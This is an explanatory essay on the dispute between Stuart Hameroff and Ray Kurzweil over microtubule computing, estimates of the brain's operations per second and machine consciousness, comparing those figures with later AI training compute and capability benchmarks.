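# Stuart Hameroff and Ray Kurzweil on microtubules, brain capacity and machine consciousness

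## What did Hameroff and Kurzweil say in New York in 2009?

Stuart Hameroff is an American anesthesiologist who has argued since the 1980s that microtubules, tiny protein cylinders inside cells, process information in the brain. Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who predicts that computers will match human intelligence by 2029. Both men spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of machine intelligence, in New York on 3 and 4 October 2009. They disagree about how much computing the brain does, which affects how soon a machine could match it. They also disagree about whether computing alone could make a machine conscious.

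The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research nonprofit, organized the Summit, the fourth in a yearly series. It was named after the singularity, a future period of very rapid change driven by machines more intelligent than humans. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used the word in this sense before Kurzweil, whose books did much to popularize it. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, put the audience at more than 800 and the price of a weekend ticket at $498. Two hedge fund managers had flown in from London because they thought the Singularity was vital to their long-term investments. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, wanted the 2009 program to include consciousness and quantum computing (KurzweilAI, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, 2009), which made room for Hameroff, an anesthesiologist.

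The crowd was friendly to Kurzweil but not credulous. In *Singularity Summit 2009*, the science blogger Razib Khan reported that when the engineer Itamar Arel suggested machines with general intelligence might be about ten years away and asked for a show of hands, most of the audience disagreed.

### Neurons, microtubules and the hard problem

A neuron is a cell that carries electrical signals. Its branching dendrites receive signals from other neurons, and when the combined input passes a threshold, the cell fires a pulse down a long fiber, the axon. A synapse is the junction where that pulse affects the next cell, usually by triggering the release of a chemical. Ebner and Hameroff note in *Lateral Information Processing by Spiking Neurons* that modelers commonly treat firings and synaptic transmissions like the bits of a silicon computer. Estimates of the brain's computing power are usually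 based only on these firings and transmissions.

Microtubules, one level further down, are hollow cylinders about 25 nanometres wide. Each is a lattice of many copies of a protein called tubulin, and together they form part of the cell's internal skeleton. They are not unique to the brain. In a dividing cell, they make up the spindles that pull the chromosomes apart. Hameroff first noticed them there in the early 1970s, as a medical student at a microscope. In his memoir, *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* (2014), he recalls wondering how the spindles "knew" where to go. When he moved to Tucson, the head of anesthesiology at the University of Arizona gave him a paper reporting that anesthetics break microtubules down, and told him to study anesthetics if he wanted to figure out consciousness. According to his University of Arizona biography, he joined the department in 1977, and he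 stayed there.

Anesthetics interest Hameroff because they remove consciousness while much of the brain's other activity continues. The philosopher David Chalmers calls the question of why consciousness exists at all the "hard problem". He presented it in 1994 at a Tucson conference that Hameroff helped to organize. The "easy" problems concern how the brain learns, remembers and controls behavior. Solving all of them would still leave open why those processes come with experience, for instance why damage to the body hurts as well as making us pull away.

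### Kurzweil's position before the Summit

Kurzweil had set out his estimates of brain capacity in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). To estimate how many calculations per second a computer would need to do what the brain does, he scaled up from parts of the brain that engineers had already imitated in software.

One of Kurzweil's estimates comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who reckoned that the image-processing layer of the retina detects edges and motion ten million times a second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions to match each detection. The whole brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, which gives roughly 10^14 instructions per second. Lloyd Watts's software for locating sounds leads to about the same number, and a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum leads to about 10^15. Kurzweil then adopts 10^16 operations per second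 to be conservative.

That figure is for what he calls functional simulation, meaning software that performs as well as the brain by any method. Copying a particular person's mind would take more, and for this estimate he does count synapses. He assumes 10^11 neurons with about 10^3 connections each and a reset time of five milliseconds per connection, which gives about 10^16 synaptic events per second. He then allows 10^3 calculations per event to capture the complicated behavior of dendrites. The total is 10^19 calculations per second, which he treats as an upper bound.

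Both numbers describe hardware. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy 10^16 operations per second by around 2020, and thought the software would take about a decade longer. He therefore expects a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who converses in writing with the computer and a person cannot tell them apart. He put the singularity in 2045. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, AI Impacts accepts that he regarded software as essential, but objects that his case for software progress shows rapid growth without showing that it would be rapid enough.

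Kurzweil also replies to Hameroff in the book. By 2005, Hameroff and the physicist Roger Penrose had been arguing for about ten years that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules. They review this theory, known as Orch OR, in *Consciousness in the universe* (2014). Kurzweil sees little evidence that microtubules perform quantum computing or that any such computing contributes to thought. He quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd, who called the brain "a hot, wet place" and thought it poorly suited to delicate quantum states. Kurzweil adds that working simulations of brain regions leave out microtubules, and that networks mixing living and artificial neurons perform much like networks of only living neurons, though he grants that those experiments are not definitive.

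Kurzweil argues that even if Hameroff and Penrose are right, the brain would be proof that quantum computing is feasible, and engineers could build the same mechanism into a machine. He expects that even if microtubules make each neuron a billion times more complicated than he had assumed, this would delay brain-level hardware by only about 24 years.

Most of this concerns the quantum theory. Hameroff's claim about capacity needs no quantum physics, and only two of the replies apply to it. One is that simulations work well without microtubules, and the other is that extra complexity would only add years of delay. The evidence for the first was thin in 2005, because software that locates sounds or simulates 10,000 cerebellar neurons is far simpler than a brain.

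### Hameroff's talk

Hameroff had stated his views just as publicly in a talk at Google, *A New Marriage of Brain and Computer*, subtitled "Why 'The Singularity' Is Bogus", which circulated online in 2008. In the abstract, he complains that consciousness has only become more elusive since scientists began to describe the brain as a computer, and he proposes quantum computation in microtubules as a solution. Yet he was never hostile to moving minds out of bodies. His 1987 book *Ultimate Computing* ends with human consciousness downloaded into large arrays of microtubules, which Danaylov (2013), in *Dr. Stuart Hameroff*, calls a "Singularity-like vision".

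Hameroff had a twenty-minute slot at the Summit late on the first morning, for a talk titled "Neural Substrates of Consciousness and the 'Conscious Pilot' Model". The most detailed first-hand account comes from Ari Schulman, who was liveblogging for The New Atlantis (2009) and found the talk scattered and full of jargon. Hameroff immediately set aside the easy problems and turned to consciousness itself. He told the audience that the best marker of consciousness is gamma synchrony, in which the electrical activity of many neurons rises and falls in step, 30 to 90 times a second.

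The conscious pilot was Hameroff's newest idea. He had published it as *The "conscious pilot"* (2009), and in the title of a June 2009 conference paper he compared its movement through the brain to that of a computer worm. He starts from the fact that people do a great deal without paying attention to it. A daydreaming driver, for example, still steers and brakes. Hameroff attributes such behavior to ordinary computation in networks of neurons, running on autopilot, and asks what changes when consciousness is added.

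His answer involves gap junctions, which connect some neurons in addition to synapses. These protein channels join two neighboring cells directly and synchronize their electrical states. As he explains in *How quantum brain biology can rescue conscious free will* (2012), dendrites linked in this way weigh their inputs collectively, even though the cells' axons need not fire together. Because gap junctions open and close, the membership of the synchronized group keeps changing, and the group can move through the brain. This moving group is the pilot, and it influences what the person does by adjusting the thresholds at which neurons fire.

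When asked about evidence a month after the Summit, in Dench's *Interview with Stuart Hameroff* (2009), Hameroff pointed to mice that researchers had bred without the main gap junction protein. He said the mice survived and behaved, but lacked gamma synchrony and were less clever than normal mice. "Maybe they're zombie mice," he suggested, meaning animals that act without experiencing anything. The mice's impairment is evidence that gap junctions help with cognition, but it doesn't show that the mice lack experiences, because nobody has a test for whether a mouse has them. If gamma synchrony does accompany consciousness, researchers could use it to identify where and when consciousness occurs, but it would not answer Chalmers's question of why synchronized cells should feel anything. Hameroff relies on Orch OR to explain that.

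Near the end, Hameroff turned to the Singularity. Schulman noted that under Hameroff's microtubule model, the brain performs 10^25 operations per second. That is a billion times Kurzweil's working figure of 10^16 and a million times Kurzweil's upper bound. Hameroff reaches his figure by counting switches inside each neuron instead of synapses.

Schulman thought the whole exercise was ridiculous, including Kurzweil's side of it, because neither a brain nor a computer has a fundamental unit called an operation, and one machine may need thousands of steps to do what another does in one. The objection is strong here because Kurzweil's 10^16 is an estimate of what a computer would need to match the brain's performance, while Hameroff's 10^25 is a count of events that he believes take place in the tissue. The larger number would mean more work for an engineer only if those events contribute to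 what the brain can do.

Little time remained after a clip from Steven Spielberg's film *A.I.* Hameroff took one question, and the moderator cut off his answer. Khan, like Schulman, was unimpressed. Khan recognized the material as "basically the same presentation" Hameroff had given at an earlier conference, Beyond Belief, "cribbed" from *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose's 1989 book arguing that consciousness is not computation. The talk therefore very likely included the quantum argument, although Schulman's notes do not mention it.

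Schulman also does not report Hameroff saying that his figure would delay AI, but Hameroff has said so elsewhere. In the Skeptiko podcast episode *Dr. Stuart Hameroff On Quantum Consciousness and Moving Singularity Goal Posts*, he put the brain at 10^26 operations per second and said this pushed the goalpost "way, way downstream into the future", even before "the quantum business" came into it. In the 2014 memoir, he gives the number as 10^27 and writes that it moved the target for AI "far into the future" and made him unpopular with AI researchers. He places that argument before his first meeting with Penrose in 1992, so it predates his quantum theory and is the older of his two complaints about AI.

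He also doesn't think a machine must be conscious to be intelligent. He replied "Exactly" when Dench suggested that a sophisticated computer could have a lot of intelligence but no consciousness.

### Nielsen, and Kurzweil's reply that evening

The next speaker was Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing, who spoke about what quantum computers are and are not. Khan rated it among the best technical talks he had seen for a mixed audience. He writes that Hameroff was "kind of aggressive" in the questions afterward, and that Nielsen seemed to stretch out one answer to avoid a follow-up. Khan does not record what Hameroff asked. This exchange is the closest thing to an open argument about quantum physics in accounts of the weekend, and Kurzweil took no part in it.

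Hameroff and Kurzweil did not hold a debate. Kurzweil closed the first day with informal remarks on the other speakers' talks, and according to Schulman's notes for The New Atlantis, he began with quantum physics. He did not think that AI would need quantum computing to pass the Turing test, or that quantum phenomena were involved in brain processes. He then asked whether they might be necessary for consciousness, and gave an answer that Schulman called rambling and did not write down. Schulman found the question odd, since it is hard to see how quantum phenomena could play a part in consciousness but not in the brain.

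These remarks contradict Orch OR. In his notes on the session, Schulman has Kurzweil answering Chalmers by name and doesn't mention Hameroff or microtubules, so the remarks may not have been a reply to Hameroff, even though he was on the program that morning. Kurzweil's reported remarks also don't address the figure of 10^25. Even if he was right on every point about quantum physics, the brain could still have a billion times the capacity he had assumed, because ordinary switching would be enough to produce it.

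Kurzweil had an obvious chance to respond to Hameroff on the second day, in a talk titled "Critics of the Singularity". According to The New Atlantis, he discussed people who say computers will never do certain things, and proposals to give up dangerous technologies. Its report does not mention microtubules. He was confident but brief about consciousness. According to Myers, he predicted that machines will one day be conscious and asked the doubters in the audience how anyone would test for it.

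### The 2013 congress

The two men again shared a program at GF2045, a congress on extending human life through technology, in New York on 15 and 16 June 2013. Dambrot (2013) describes both talks in *The world according to Itskov*. Kurzweil theorized that the neocortex, the part of the brain that handles perception, language and abstract thought, is a hierarchy of some 300 million pattern recognizers, each a cluster of about 100 neurons. Hameroff, with Penrose joining by video, proposed uploading a mind by teleporting the quantum states of its microtubules into another material, which would destroy the original states.

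Kurzweil was clearer about his target this time. Danaylov, who met Hameroff there, writes that the "usually mild-mannered" Kurzweil went out of his way to say that Orch OR was totally wrong, while others at the congress called it speculative, untestable or unscientific. Danaylov does not give Kurzweil's reasons. Kurzweil's own theory did not involve microtubules, since its basic unit was a group of a hundred neurons, whereas Hameroff was looking for the mind inside individual neurons.

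## How does Hameroff reach his figure, and does it hold up?

Hameroff and the AI researchers he disagrees with estimate the brain's capacity in the same way. They choose a part of the brain to treat as a switch, count the switches, and multiply by how often each one operates. In his memoir, Hameroff gives the AI researchers' sum as follows:

10^11 neurons × 10^3 synapses per neuron × 10^2 signals per second = 10^16 operations per second

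His own switch is the tubulin. Hameroff and Penrose assume that a neuron contains 10^9 tubulins, that each has two states, and that each changes state at 10 megahertz, or ten million times a second:

10^9 tubulins × 10^7 switches per second = 10^16 operations per second per neuron

10^16 × 10^11 neurons = 10^27 operations per second per brain

One neuron therefore gets the capacity that the other sum gives to the whole brain.

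Hameroff's totals vary because he changes the inputs. In the Skeptiko interview he used 10^8 tubulins per neuron, which gives 10^15 operations per neuron and 10^26 per brain. The 10^25 that Schulman noted at the Summit implies 10^14 per neuron, so either the tubulin count or the switching rate must be ten times lower than in the interview. His account of the AI researchers' estimate also varies. On Skeptiko he attributed to them a thousand synapses per neuron, a thousand firings a second and a total of about 10^15. With 10^11 neurons, those numbers multiply to 10^17, so he overstated the gap between the two totals by a factor of 100.

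The tubulin count is possible. Sahu, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) report 1,625 tubulins per micrometre of microtubule in *Atomic water channel controlling remarkable properties of a single brain microtubule*, so 10^9 tubulins would form about 60 centimetres of microtubule. A large neuron could hold that much because many microtubules run side by side along its branches. Small neurons hold less, so applying the same count to all 10^11 neurons is generous, but even a hundredfold error would not close a gap this large.

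The switching rate is a bigger problem. Hameroff and Penrose note that proteins change shape on timescales from a millionth to a hundred-billionth of a second, which would allow 10^6 to 10^11 switches a second. In the memoir, Hameroff introduces 10 megahertz with the words "for example".

### The microtubule automaton

The calculation grew out of a model Hameroff developed in the 1980s. In 1982 he and an engineer, Rich Watt, described microtubules as Boolean switching circuits, in which on-off elements combine by logical rules. He then learned about cellular automata, which are grids of cells that can each be in one of a few states. At each time step, every cell takes a new state according to a fixed rule based on the states of its neighbors. Simple rules can produce patterns that travel across the grid and collide, and some automata can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer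 can.

The wall of a microtubule looks like such a grid. Its tubulins usually form 13 columns in a hexagonal pattern, so each one has six neighbors. In papers from 1984 to 1990, Hameroff and several physicists treated each tubulin's electric dipole, the uneven distribution of charge across the protein, as its state. They then modeled the forces between neighboring dipoles. In their simulations, patterns moved along the cylinder, and two patterns that met could produce a third. Hameroff writes that the patterns could compute and "learn".

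An automaton of this kind needs a clock, and Hameroff took his from the physicist Herbert Fröhlich. In 1968 Fröhlich proposed that if energy flows fast enough into a set of molecules that can vibrate at many frequencies, it will collect in the lowest of them. According to *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics*, the energy stays spread out until the rate of supply passes a threshold, and the surplus then collects in the lowest frequency. The molecules would then vibrate in step. Fröhlich had mainly considered proteins in the cell membrane, but Hameroff met him in Stuttgart in 1986 and persuaded him that microtubules were good candidates. With a Danish colleague, Steen Rasmussen, Hameroff then worked out how much information microtubules could process if each vibration were one tick of the clock.

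None of this requires quantum computing, because at any tick a tubulin is in one state or the other, like a transistor. Hameroff writes that he understood only years later that Fröhlich's effect was quantum, but his capacity calculation would work with any mechanism that kept time. The simulations showed that a lattice of tubulins could compute if the tubulins obeyed the rules the modelers gave them. Experiments would have to show whether real tubulins obey such rules.

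### The argument from Paramecium

Hameroff's favorite evidence that something inside cells computes is Paramecium, a single-celled organism. It swims, finds food, mates, avoids obstacles and predators and, he says, learns, all without synapses. He credits its microtubules for these abilities. He used to tell AI researchers, "Simulate a paramecium before worrying about a brain!"

Hameroff is right that a cell can behave flexibly without synapses, and this counts against treating a neuron as a simple on-off switch. It is weaker evidence for computing in microtubules. Paramecium swims with cilia, beating hairs that contain microtubules, so it would need microtubules even if they were only moving parts. When it bumps into something, calcium flows in through channels in its outer membrane and the cilia reverse their beat. This is an electrical signal of the same general kind as a neuron's, and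 the usual estimates of brain capacity already count such signals. Nothing in Paramecium's behavior suggests that it needs 10^16 operations a second.

### Do tubulins switch ten million times a second?

The most detailed criticism came from a group of Australian chemists and physicists led by Jeffrey Reimers of the University of Sydney. Reimers told Zyga (2009), in *Study Rules Out Fröhlich Condensates in Quantum Consciousness Model*, that they had planned to simulate the protein's full motion and give the Penrose-Hameroff theory a better foundation. They began with Fröhlich's effect and found that it has weak, strong and coherent forms. In the weak and strong forms, energy collects at low frequencies, but the vibrations are not in step. Only the coherent form has the order that Orch OR needs. They calculated that it would last for less than one vibration and require temperatures of up to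 100 million kelvin.

They aimed this at the quantum theory, but it also undermines the capacity figure by removing the tubulins' shared clock. The weak form might well occur in living cells, but its vibrations are out of step and cannot synchronize billions of tubulins. Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues (2013), in *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness*, add that even the classical effects become significant only when parts of the system are hotter than 500 kelvin, about 230°C, while the rest is at room temperature. Automata can run without a shared clock, but Hameroff would then need another reason to expect 10 megahertz.

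Hameroff and Penrose reply that the Australians had simulated a microtubule as a single line of tubulins. An earlier simulation of the whole curved surface had found peaks of Fröhlich vibration at points that match where other proteins attach to real microtubules. The match is interesting, but it concerns where the vibrations occur, and the objection was that they would not stay in step. *Terahertz radiation induces non-thermal structural changes associated with Fröhlich condensation* (2015) later presented experimental evidence for Fröhlich's effect in a protein crystal. The crystal was driven by outside radiation, and the experiment did not involve microtubules.

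In *The Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness is Not Biologically Feasible*, Laura McKemmish, Reimers and the same colleagues also disputed the switching itself. As they describe it, Orch OR requires tubulins to flip quickly and in unison between two shapes. They found that the known change of shape is an irreversible chemical reaction, not a vibration. It depends on GTP, a small molecule that cells split to release energy. Splitting one GTP molecule yields roughly 10^-19 joules, so 10^27 such switches a second would take about 100 megawatts, while the brain runs on about 20 watts.

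Hameroff (2010) at first rejected all of this criticism, writing in the abstract of a Google talk, *Clarifying the Tubulin bit/qubit*, that the critics had disproved only their own misrepresentation and were "wrong on all counts". In their later review, Hameroff and Penrose agreed that driving the oscillations with GTP would need too much energy and produce too much heat. They also called their earlier descriptions of shape-changing tubulins "admittedly, though unintentionally, misleading". They now proposed that a tubulin switches when electrons shift inside it, or when the magnetic orientation of those electrons flips, while the protein's shape hardly changes.

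This version escapes the objection about GTP, but it is much less definite. The electric dipoles come from London forces, weak attractions that arise because the electrons in neighboring molecules fluctuate together. Reimers and colleagues answer that these are fluctuations, not states. They were writing about quantum bits, but an ordinary bit must also keep its value until the next step reads it. Hameroff and his co-authors answered them in *Reply to criticism of the 'Orch OR qubit'* (2014).

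### The measurements from Tsukuba

Hameroff and Penrose rely most on experiments by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group at the National Institute for Materials Science in Tsukuba, Japan. Sahu and colleagues in the group bought pig-brain tubulin, assembled it into microtubules and laid single ones across tiny gold electrodes. They passed an alternating current through each microtubule and varied the frequency. Resistance fell sharply at eight frequencies between 12 and 204 megahertz. To guard against artifacts, the team kept only the drops that appeared with three different circuits. The drops disappeared when the team removed the water from the microtubule's hollow core.

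The lowest peak is close to Hameroff's 10 megahertz. But a resonance is a frequency at which an object responds strongly to an outside push, and it need not involve switching between stored states. A tuning fork, for example, resonates 440 times a second without computing anything. The team infers that living cells will behave in the same way because the vibration persisted when they dipped microtubules in serum, but they did not record it in a living neuron.

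The group's own interpretation raises a further difficulty. They report that the tubulins act together so completely that a microtubule of any length behaves like a single protein molecule. If so, a microtubule of 40,000 tubulins is one oscillator, but Hameroff's calculation requires 40,000 switches, each able to differ from the one beside it.

A companion paper by Sahu, Ghosh and colleagues, *Multi-level memory-switching properties of a single brain microtubule* (2013), comes closer to what Hameroff needs. The team applied voltage pulses to single microtubules and found that each pulse left the microtubule conducting at a new level, which a weaker pulse could read afterward. They could distinguish about 500 levels, and the current settled within a few nanoseconds, fast enough for 10 megahertz. That is real memory, but 500 levels amount to about nine bits for the whole microtubule, while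 Hameroff's automaton stores one bit in every tubulin. When the team imaged tubulins with a scanning microscope, they saw the center of charge move by 0.3 nanometres, but they used up to three volts at the tip, and the voltage across a resting neuron's membrane is less than a tenth of a volt. The team describes the link between dipoles and memory states as "not the complete evidence".

No laboratory outside the group seems to have reproduced the megahertz peaks. Other researchers used a different method, recording the electrical activity of microtubule sheets and bundles held at a constant voltage. According to *Low-energy amplitude-modulated radiofrequency electromagnetic fields as a systemic treatment for cancer*, a review that discusses those recordings, the microtubules oscillated at 29 and 39 hertz, probably because ions were flowing in and out between the tubulins. This doesn't contradict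 the Tsukuba results, since a structure can have many resonances. But these oscillations arose without an alternating current to drive them, and they were more than 250,000 times slower than the rate in Hameroff's calculation.

### From switching to computing

Even if tubulins do switch at 10 megahertz, the switching would still have to affect what neurons do, and Hameroff and Penrose suggest several ways it could. Microtubules are the tracks along which cells carry supplies to their synapses, so the states of the tubulins might determine where the supplies go. They might also determine where other proteins attach, and so affect the neuron's shape and connections. Synaptic activity might also affect the tubulins through an enzyme called CaMKII, which responds to that activity. The enzyme has six arms whose spacing matches the tubulin lattice, and it might write information there.

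These are reasonable ideas about learning and growth, and some of them may be right, but they don't require fast switching. Moving material along a dendrite and building a synapse take far longer than a ten-millionth of a second, and a lattice that changed its state ten million times a second would be poorly suited to storing where the material should go.

The speed would be useful if, as has been suggested, microtubules help to decide from moment to moment whether the neuron fires. Hameroff and Penrose cite recordings by Naundorf and colleagues from neurons in the cortex of living animals, in which the voltage that triggered a pulse varied from one pulse to the next more than the standard model of the neuron predicts. They infer that some unknown factor inside the cell affects firing. Naundorf's group had a more ordinary explanation, that the sodium channels which start the pulse help one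 another to open. On Hameroff's account, a neuron firing 100 times a second would perform 10^14 tubulin operations for every pulse. That could be reasonable, since a computer may run for a week to produce a yes or a no. But nobody has shown that changing only the fast switching in a neuron changes its firing.

Ultrasound does not yet clearly offer such a test, although it works at megahertz frequencies and can reach the brain through the skull. Hameroff and Penrose mention that it improved the mood of patients with chronic pain, perhaps by exciting their microtubules. A later pilot study based on the same idea, *Home-administered unfocused transcranial ultrasound in subjective cognitive decline and dementia*, calls the mechanism hypothetical and reports no direct evidence that ultrasound at the intensities it used affects microtubules in an intact human brain.

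Without evidence of this kind, a count of molecular events is little evidence of computing. A glass of water contains nearly 10^25 molecules, and each one changes orientation about a trillion times a second. That makes roughly 10^37 changes of state per second, ten billion times Hameroff's largest figure for the brain. Hameroff and Penrose are careful to call their number a "potential" capacity.

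### The energy check

Physics also limits how many of those events could be computer-like operations. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this is 3 × 10^-21 joules. A brain that used all of its 20 watts to erase bits could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

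If each of Hameroff's operations erased a bit, 10^27 per second would need at least 3 megawatts, enough for a few thousand homes. The smaller totals also fail, since 10^26 would need 300 kilowatts and the Summit's 10^25 would need 30 kilowatts. His figures imply about 10^20 tubulins in the brain, and the limit allows each of them roughly 70 erasures a second. The slow oscillations at 29 and 39 hertz would fit within that limit, but 10 megahertz is about 150,000 times too fast.

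Hameroff could reasonably reply that Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, not to changing a state. A reversible flip, meaning one that can be undone, may in principle use almost no energy, and theorists have shown that any computation can in principle be done in reversible steps. If tubulins flip reversibly, 10^27 flips per second would break no law of physics.

But the reply undermines the comparison that made the number impressive. Ordinary computers overwrite information at nearly every step, so a reversible flip is not the same as a computer operation, and 10^27 flips cannot be compared directly with 10^16 operations. The reply also fits badly with the automaton. If a tubulin's next state depends only on the net pull of its neighbors, many different patterns will lead to the same next pattern, which erases the information about which one came before. Overwriting an old memory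 with a new one also erases information.

Joseph Carlsmith used the same limit in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Neurons fire much less often than 100 times a second on average, and he estimated that between 10^13 and 10^15 signals cross synapses each second, so the 10^16 that Hameroff attributes to AI researchers is itself probably too high. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second would be enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 would be required at under 10 percent. The energy limit holds whatever the brain computes with, but most of his evidence comes from conventional neuroscience, and someone who believes in microtubule computing could object to that.

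Philip Kurian, a physicist at Howard University, has more recently defended the idea that cells compute far faster than neurons fire. In *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* (2025), he uses superradiance and the basic speed limits of physics to estimate how much computing life on Earth could have done, including life without neurons. Superradiance occurs when many molecules that have absorbed light give it off together, faster than any of them would alone. Kurian and his collaborators had reported signs of it from the amino acid tryptophan in microtubules under ultraviolet light. His results are upper bounds that depend on treating these very fast optical events as operations, and no experiment has yet connected such events to the firing of a neuron.

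## Would a larger brain capacity delay human-level AI?

Hameroff thinks it would. He wrote in the memoir that his total pushed the target for AI "far into the future", and he said much the same on Skeptiko. The inference needs a premise that he attributes to his opponents. As he recalls, they held that a computer that reached 10^16 operations per second would do whatever a brain does and be conscious.

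That is cruder than anything in Kurzweil's book, which treats speed as necessary but expects the software to take longer. But Hameroff needs only the weaker premise that a machine must perform at least as many operations per second as the brain, whatever else it needs.

### How long would the delay be?

If the premise is true, computing power must grow from 10^16 to between 10^25 and 10^27 operations per second, which takes 30 to 37 doublings. The delay would be 30 to 37 years if computing power doubles every year, or 45 to 55 years if it doubles every 18 months. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 would move to between 2059 and 2084. He replied that a billionfold error would add only 24 years, which implies that computing power doubles about every ten months.

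Today's hardware falls far short of the higher figures. An Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies have bought in very large numbers, performs about 10^15 operations per second and draws up to 700 watts. Ten of them reach Kurzweil's 10^16, but reaching 10^25 would take ten billion and about 7 terawatts, roughly twice the world's average electricity output. Newer chips are more efficient, but by far less than the factor required.

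If the premise holds, Hameroff is right that human-level AI is decades away, but the larger brain capacity would only delay it. Chipmakers may fail to deliver another 37 doublings, though physics leaves plenty of room for them, since Landauer's limit allows 10^25 bit erasures per second for tens of kilowatts.

### Does a machine need the brain's operations?

The premise is much harder to defend than the arithmetic. Computationalism is the view that the mind, including consciousness, depends on the computation performed and not on the material performing it. An AI engineer needs to accept only part of this view, that software can do the brain's tasks without reproducing its tissue. Similarly, a computer that simulated a pocket calculator down to the movement of charge in every transistor would need an enormous number of operations for each key press, but it needs only a few to do the same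 sums.

A well-known thought experiment applies this to the brain by replacing a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes it in *Can computers become conscious?*, a 2016 talk replying to Penrose, as his colleagues' argument that a machine could be conscious. It is more convincing as an argument about what a machine can do. If every chip sends the signals that the old neuron would have sent, the rest of the brain receives the same input as before, and the person goes on talking and working, whether or not they are still conscious.

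Hameroff could object to the words "the same job". In his theory, microtubules help to control when a neuron fires, so a chip that copied only the standard model of a neuron would send the wrong signals. An artificial brain that left out the function of microtubules would therefore work less well.

This is a fair objection, but it doesn't show that a chip would need 10^16 operations per neuron. The chip would have to match the effect of the switching on the neuron's output, and a much shorter calculation might predict that output well enough. Some calculations have no known shortcut, but Hameroff would have to show that neurons perform one of them. Even then, he would have shown only that a copy of the brain needs the extra operations, and a machine of a different design might do the same work without them.

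The fine detail could matter more for copying a particular person than for building a machine that does an accountant's work, since that machine doesn't have to be a copy of any accountant. Aaronson calls it "an enormous question" how much detail a copy would need to behave almost exactly like the original, and that detail might include the insides of neurons.

### What AI can do with 10^26 operations

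AI companies have, in effect, been testing the premise that human-level AI must match the brain's operations, because they build capable systems without trying to match them at any level. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This figure is a total for all of training, not a rate per second.

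On Hameroff's count, a brain running at 10^25 operations per second would perform the 10^26 operations used to train these models in ten seconds, and at 10^27 it would need a tenth of a second. At Kurzweil's 10^16, it would need about 300 years.

Replying to backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may be exceptions that used more. He considers a figure of 3 × 10^26 for one of them, Claude Fable 5, which would take 30 seconds at 10^25 per second.

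The units don't match exactly. An operation in training is usually an addition or multiplication of two numbers, while Hameroff counts a single protein changing between two states. A circuit that multiplies two numbers contains hundreds or thousands of switches. Even if each training operation counted as a thousand switchings, a brain performing 10^25 switchings per second would still do as much computation as the whole training run in under three hours.

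It is also fairer to compare a rate per second with the computing a finished model does as it runs than with the computing used to train it. Nesov guesses that the Claude Opus 4 models use about 450 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, for each token, which is a word or piece of a word. At two operations per parameter and 100 tokens per second, that is about 10^14 operations per second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's working figure and a hundred-billionth of 10^25. Nesov's number is an outsider's guess, but even if it were a thousand times too low, 10^25 would still be a hundred million times higher than the model's rate.

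A better objection in Hameroff's favor is that Claude learned largely from what people had written, so human brains had already done much of the thinking. The total computation used to train Claude is therefore a poor measure of how much it takes to develop intelligence from scratch. But this doesn't show that human-level AI would be delayed, because engineers have the text and are free to use it.

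This would matter little if the models weren't capable. The research group METR measures their capability by time horizon, which *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) defines as how long people need for software tasks that an AI completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported in November 2026 that horizons had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers and were doubling about every 3.6 months.

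The measure has problems. Fithian reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking them two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. AIs also perform worse on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times too long.

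AI models do worst on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But within a year, the best test designs improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

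*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 real, paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare each result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. In October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects to that standard. Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 percent by July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) from the Chinese outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 in November.

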